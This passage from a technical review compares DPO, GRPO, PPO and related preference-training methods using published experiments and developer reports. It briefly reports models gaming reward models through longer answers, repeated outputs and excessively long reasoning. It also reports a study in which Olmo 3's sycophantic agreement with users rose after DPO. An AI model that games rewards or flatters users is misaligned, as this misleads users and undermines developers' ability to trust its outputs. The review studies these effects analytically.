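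For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored responses to 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users, and DPO trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results. The headings of the paper's main chat table are in the wrong order, so the columns below follow a later table that repeats some of the scores.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
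|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beats offline DPO by 23 to 30 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a difference several times larger than the gaps between direct losses in the controlled comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. The choice between online DPO and GRPO matters less and has no consistent winner. DPO leads by 7.9, 3.7 and 5.1 points in the first three columns and GRPO leads by 3.9 in the last, so which loss scores higher on Arena-Hard depends on the judge.

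Lanchantin and colleagues used the same starting model and reward for all versions, but not exactly the same amount of computation. GRPO trains on every response in the group, while DPO trains on only two, which saves memory. Semi-online training saves time because it can generate many responses in parallel between refreshes. The reported error estimates for mathematics cover only variation in the sampled answers, so small differences could disappear if training were repeated.

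The results do agree with Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where online sampling also improved DPO.

### Why online DPO and GRPO behave alike

A short calculation explains the close results in mathematics. Suppose the model writes $N$ solutions to a problem, of which $k$ are correct and earn a reward of 1. Lanchantin and colleagues use a form of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Each correct solution then has an advantage of $1-k/N$ and each incorrect one $-k/N$. Leaving out the KL term, GRPO moves the policy in the direction

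$$\frac{k(N-k)}{N}\,\Big[\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta}^{\,\text{correct}}-\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta}^{\,\text{incorrect}}\Big],$$

where the bars denote averages over the correct and incorrect solutions.

Online DPO picks one solution of each kind at random. If the reference policy is also refreshed at every update, it equals the current policy, both log-ratios are zero and the weight on the pair is one half. The average DPO step is then

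$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Big[\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta}^{\,\text{correct}}-\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta}^{\,\text{incorrect}}\Big].$$

For a single problem, the DPO and GRPO losses push the model in the same direction on average, but they weight problems differently. With eight solutions, GRPO gives a problem a weight of 2 when four are correct and 0.875 when only one is, so it emphasises problems that the model solves about half the time. DPO gives both problems the same weight. If all the solutions are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem under either method.

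The calculation may also explain why Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial improvement when they averaged the DPO loss over every possible pair of correct and incorrect solutions. Using more pairs leaves the average direction unchanged and only reduces noise. Combining this loss with GRPO's didn't help either.

The match is exact only when the reference is fully up to date. With an older reference, DPO gives more weight to pairs whose ordering has become worse since the last refresh. For chat, DPO uses only the best and worst responses and ignores the size of the reward difference, whereas GRPO uses every response and its score. The losses can therefore differ more on chat, which is consistent with the larger gaps in the chat table.

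Updating the reference model during training removes DPO's pull toward the original model, much like the moving reference in PPO. This made training on mathematics more stable. With a fixed reference, answers were more likely to become very short as accuracy fell.

Online DPO had other stability problems, including runs that suddenly diverged. A larger epsilon in the Adam optimizer reduced these problems. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size plus epsilon, so when epsilon is tiny, Adam can take full-sized steps even if the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise.

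However, adding an SFT term did not help. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen responses were losing little probability even without it, unlike in the offline experiments on likelihood displacement.

### Seventeen algorithms with the same search budget

Two losses and one starting model are a narrow basis for a general ranking. Spangher and colleagues compared far more methods on a much smaller model, training versions of Gemma 2B with 17 algorithms on TL;DR summaries and HH-RLHF dialogue. They used a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, for summaries, also tried a rule-based reward that combined word overlap with a length penalty. They gave each algorithm the same tuning budget, with three learning rates, three KL penalty strengths and three values of an algorithm-specific setting.

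The leading group contains methods from both families: DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and best-of-N cloning. REINFORCE is a simpler predecessor of PPO without clipping, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several samples. PPO is not in the group. Spangher and colleagues suggest that its clipping, which limits each update, and the KL penalty together restrict the policy too much.

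The benchmark's version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so its high ranking does not show that offline training is enough. The benchmark compares DPO with reinforcement learning when both use fresh responses, and its result on that question is consistent with that of Lanchantin and colleagues.

PPO's low ranking is harder to reconcile with the results on APPS. The shared hyperparameter search covered the learning rate and the KL penalty, while Xu and colleagues got their largest gains in programming from normalised advantages and larger batches. Summarisation and dialogue may also need less of this tuning, as PPO's small gains on HH-RLHF suggest. When trained with the learned reward model, most algorithms did best on summaries at the lowest learning rate in the grid, so even an equal search may not have tried low enough rates for many of them.

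The final ranking is also blurred by the judge. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that it was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a true win rate $p$ appears as

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p.$$

A model that truly wins 60% of its comparisons would appear to win 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If two methods' errors are independent, their measured win rates would need to differ by about 10 points, or their true win rates by about 25, to separate them clearly. The benchmark can identify a group of good methods but can't rank the methods within it. The training data contain human preferences, but the outcome is again an AI judge's preference.

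### Over-optimisation in both families

Over-optimisation happens when a policy keeps gaining reward without getting better at what people want. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 0.1 for every extra 100 tokens. If two answers are equally good but one is 500 tokens longer, the RLHF optimum with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's by $e^5$, or about 148, compared with the reference policy. DPO trained on plentiful labels from the same reward model has the same ideal optimum, so switching to DPO does not remove the error.

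During online training, the policy can exploit such an error step by step. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The researchers limited this by choosing the final checkpoint with a length-normalized reward. A fixed set of pairs also contains biases, but the policy cannot produce new examples of them for a reward model to score highly.

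The effect on mathematics was more serious. GPT-4o gave all the AlpacaEval scores below.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| With online DPO on chat | 62.8 | 35.0 |
| With online DPO on mathematics | 36.2 | 58.7 |
| With online DPO on both | 65.6 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 43.5 | 67.2 |

Training the 8B model with online DPO on chat prompts nearly doubled its win rate, to well above the 70B model's, but lowered its mathematics score by 12.4 points. Chat tests alone would not have shown this drop. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts avoided it, with a program checking the mathematical answers and the reward model scoring the rest. The experiment used only DPO, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would have caused the same drop.

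PPO has similar problems. Interconnects describes the Tulu PPO models as scoring highly on AlpacaEval but being far too talkative and "a little unhinged". In the benchmark by Spangher and colleagues, some policies earned high rewards by repeating identical outputs, which lowered their win rates. Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimize, as Liu and colleagues' runs with very small values of $\beta$ showed.

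Online training also made the models' outputs less varied. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the average entropy of the next token, which is low when the model almost always favors one continuation, fell sharply under both GRPO and online DPO. This loss of variety eventually hinders training, because a problem provides no signal once all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably fix this. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but its entropy was measured on text generated by a copy of the model that was not updated during training, so a fall in the trained model could have gone undetected.

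### Safety and helpfulness

The largest reported difference between DPO and PPO is in safety. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, which has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety. They combined these into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They then scored the trained policies using models released with the dataset. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a chat model from the same project.

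| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 1.69 | 99.5 |
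| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6 |

DPO's safety rate rises by 40 points without any change to its loss. Part of the improvement comes from SFT on safe answers, which brings the starting model closer to the preference data. The rest comes from removing pairs whose answers have the same safety label. A pair of unsafe answers, for example, trains the model to make one unsafe answer more likely relative to the other.

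The last filter increases safety but reduces helpfulness because it removes the pairs in which both answers are safe. Under the labeling rule, these are the only pairs whose labels depend on helpfulness, so a model trained with DPO on the remaining data learns little besides safety.

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues use the DPO version with a helpfulness score of −2.86 and conclude that PPO, which scored 1.69, is more helpful. A less filtered DPO version scored 2.46 but was much less safe. However, when both methods start from the model with extra SFT, PPO beats every DPO version on helpfulness and all the offline ones on safety. PPO also reached 99.5% on safety without the extra SFT or any filtering, so it was much less sensitive to data preparation.

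Iterative DPO closes the safety gap with PPO but not the helpfulness gap. It trains on samples from recent versions of the model, labeled by a reward model, so those two features alone do not reproduce PPO's result here. More frequent sampling might help, as it did for Lanchantin and colleagues, or PPO might benefit from using the size of the reward rather than only the ranking. The iterative DPO model might also refuse often, which would make it safe but unhelpful, but these two scores can't distinguish refusals from poor answers.

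The ratings should be read with some caution because they come from models released with the dataset, and PPO's reward model may share those models' errors. In the Tulu experiments, which used a different starting model and different preference data, PPO led DPO on safety by 2.3 points, compared with a gap of 44 points between the unprepared DPO and PPO runs on SafeRLHF.

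## What model developers report about their own training

A developer preparing a model for release has to choose one method and build the rest of the training around it, often at a scale few academic groups can afford. Technical reports describe these choices, but the choice alone is weak evidence of a method's quality. The most useful passages give scores for the same model trained in two ways.

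### Meta's move from PPO to DPO

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta began with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses, a reward model picks the best, and the model is trained on that response with SFT. Meta added PPO for later versions of Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then switched to DPO for models of up to 405 billion parameters.

Meta gives two reasons for choosing DPO over PPO. It considers reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. In its own trials, DPO also needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Meta gives no scores for these trials, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or how good the PPO runs were.

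Meta also used much more than plain offline DPO to train Llama 3. It ran six rounds, and after each one annotators compared pairs of responses from different recent models. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt for SFT. It then ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons. This process dropped the reinforcement learning loop but kept the reward model and the repeated sampling. Meta also discarded pairs that annotators rated as close, which may have removed some of the near-identical pairs that cause likelihood displacement.

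Meta also changed the DPO loss by leaving out formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this made models repeat their endings or stop abruptly. It also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling. Llama 3 is evidence that the whole recipe can work at 405 billion parameters, but not that the DPO loss would have worked without these changes.

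### Tülu 3's trials of DPO, SimPO and PPO

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that Meta left out. The team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then direct alignment, then reinforcement learning. To choose a preference method, they trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaged its scores on their development tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and safety.

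| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

The developers chose length-normalised DPO because no other method beat the SFT checkpoint, but they ran it six times and plain DPO only once. The best run made a single pass over the data. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, below the 55.2 that plain DPO reached with three passes. Plain DPO might have improved just as much with fewer passes.

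SimPO training used only one pass over the data, yet the resulting model's average score was still about three points below the SFT checkpoint's. This may be partly because the average includes mathematics, and SimPO also lowered mathematics scores in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO more closely. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets and ran PPO with several settings on the same prompts. PPO's average stayed slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

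The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledges that more effort could have raised PPO's score. The data may also have favoured DPO. Because DPO runs were cheaper, the team had used DPO for most of its preference experiments, including the search for good data mixtures. The near-tie is a good reason to use DPO on a limited budget, but it doesn't show that PPO had reached its best.

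Data and learning rate affected the scores by similar amounts. Compared with UltraFeedback, the team's best data mixture raised the average by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 at 70 billion. On the 70B model, the final mixture scored higher than an older one at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ (74.4 vs. 71.2) but lower at $5\times10^{-7}$ (71.1 vs. 72.7), so a team that tried only the higher rate would have kept the older data.

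*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2's own base models, OLMo 2, needed much higher learning rates than the Llama recipe used. For the 32B version, DPO worked best at $2\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate Tülu 3 used at 70B.

### Pairs from a strong model and a weak one

By 2025, open developers were also using direct alignment on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3* (2025), with 3 billion parameters, and Ai2 trained *Olmo 3* (2025), with 7 and 32 billion, using preference pairs in which the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the gap in ability between the two Qwen3 models instead of a judge's comparison of the responses.

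Ai2 tested whether training on the rejected responses helped. It trained one copy of a 7B SFT model with more SFT on the chosen responses, and another with DPO on both the chosen and rejected responses.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
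| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

This ablation is much stronger evidence than Ai2's choice of DPO. Both copies were trained on the same chosen responses, so access to a better teacher can't by itself explain DPO's gain. Ai2 suspects that the chosen responses were weaker than the text the model had already learned from, which made them poor examples to imitate but still useful when contrasted with the rejected responses. The result is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO. The ablation doesn't compare DPO with any other direct loss, though, and DPO lowered the IFEval score even more than SFT did.

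In Ai2's pairs, as in *More is Less*, the source of each response reveals its label, but that shortcut may do less harm here. Both responses come from the same family of models, so they probably differ less in style, and the stronger model is better at the tested skills, averaging 83.2 against 35.1 for the weaker one.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on reasoning text, then used SFT, then APO. For answers without written reasoning, it reused the Tülu 3 preference data. It says APO was more stable than DPO and gave better results in internal tests, but it published no figures for the comparison. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's later training guide, identifies the loss as APO-Zero and reports a gain of 15 to 20 points over SFT on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. This doesn't show that APO-Zero beats DPO, because the baseline is SFT.

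Hugging Face's choice of a pointwise loss, APO, for SmolLM3 doesn't conflict with the controlled results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found little difference between pointwise and pairwise losses on a 3B model. The published SmolLM3 scores can't show whether the choice mattered, because Hugging Face changed the model again after APO. The model's performance on long documents had dropped, which Hugging Face traced to the earlier reasoning stage, though the APO examples were also limited to 24,000 tokens. Hugging Face restored this performance by averaging the weights of several APO checkpoints and mixing in 10% of an earlier checkpoint.

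### Reinforcement learning after direct alignment

Meta and Hugging Face released these models without a reinforcement learning stage. Ai2 adds one at the end, and for Tülu 3 it used PPO with a program in place of the reward model. The program gave a response a reward of 10 if its final answer was correct or it obeyed the stated constraints, and 0 otherwise. Lambert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The 405B model's scores after each stage suggest that different stages improved different abilities.

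| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO produced nearly all of the gain in chat but lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR more than made up that loss. The RLVR prompts included the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, so gains on those tests are unsurprising. RLVR added less to the overall average at smaller model sizes, with 0.4 points at 8B and 0.1 at 70B.

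A sequence like this can't show whether RLVR would have done as well without DPO before it. Ai2 tested this for Olmo 3 by running the same reinforcement learning on the 7B reasoning model with and without DPO first.

| Test | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
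| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |

DPO adds 2.6 points to the average without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the gains from the two stages mostly don't overlap. Reinforcement learning accounts for all the improvement in following exact instructions, and running DPO first makes no useful difference. DPO alone scores highest on programming. Ai2 warns that these are single runs, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small gaps on individual tests are weak evidence.

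DPO and reinforcement learning also use different information in this comparison. DPO's pairs contain long solutions by Qwen3 32B, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts. DPO might contribute less if a developer had no stronger model to copy from.

Ai2 has since extended reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. Of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models, about 21,000 are general chat, for which a language model scores each response from 0 to 1. When Ai2 trained only on prompts with exact instructions in a trial, IFEval scores rose as AlpacaEval scores fell, and training on the mixed prompts avoided this. Ai2 therefore now uses reinforcement learning for some of the training that it left to DPO in Tülu 3.

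Other developers use direct alignment in similar ways. Lambert reports that Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalised DPO on semi-online data before a final round of RLVR. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a loss that classifies responses in one offline stage, using data that a reward model had scored.

| Model | Source of the pairs | Direct loss | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
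| Llama 3 (2024) | People's choices between recent models | DPO with an SFT term | None |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4o's ratings of several models | Length-normalised DPO | PPO on mathematics and exact instructions |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Tülu 3 data; Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | APO-Zero | None |
| Olmo 3, reasoning (2025) | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | DPO | A form of GRPO on mathematics, code, exact instructions and chat |
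| LFM2 (2025) | Semi-online data | Length-normalised DPO | RLVR |

In most of these pipelines, direct alignment now comes before reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. However, Ai2 notes that most of the recent projects to build reasoning models had left out preference training, with SmolLM3 as an exception.

Skipping RLVR may leave a model weaker in mathematics and code. *Apertus* (2025), which describes open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, reports comparatively weak results in both and notes that most rival models had received extra reinforcement learning that Apertus had not yet had. That explanation is plausible, but the rivals also differ in their pretraining and SFT data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing stage.

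### Cost, software and missing results

A developer may choose DPO because it fits the schedule. Lambert and colleagues call it the more economical option. Ai2 says that reinforcement learning experiments for Olmo 3 took too long and cost too much to test every dataset and algorithm. To save time, it tuned the mixture of prompts on the 7B model and reused it for the 32B model. Ai2 also took a shortcut in the DPO stage by choosing the prompts in cheaper experiments on responses without written reasoning.

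Better software can make reinforcement learning faster without changing the quality of the results. The first reinforcement learning run for the 7B reasoning model took about 15 days. Ai2 later repeated it with new code and got similar results in 6 days. Much of the first run had been spent waiting for the model to write responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the OLMo 2 32B model, switching from PPO to GRPO removed the need for a reward model, which PPO had used to initialise its value function even though a program supplied the reward.

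Published recipes also leave out much of what didn't work. In a trial of GRPO on mathematics, SmolLM3 learned to earn more reward by writing excessively long reasoning, according to the *Reading Note*. The release announcement doesn't mention the trial. Someone who read only the announcement could take the lack of reinforcement learning as evidence that APO works better, but Hugging Face had compared APO only with DPO.

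Developers of the strongest models usually disclose even less. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had publicly available post-training data. Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, now considers DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well in recipes that combine text from many teacher models, and that most large labs have the engineers to run methods that could produce better models. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the published ablations can't test it because they cover only models that such labs have since surpassed.

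Even a good ablation covers only what the developer measures. None of the ten tests in Ai2's ablations measures how often a model agrees sycophantically with users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured this for Olmo 3 7B and found that the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The model's DPO data contained 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta-learning pairs alone, so at least part of the increase comes from the choice of pairs and not from DPO itself.
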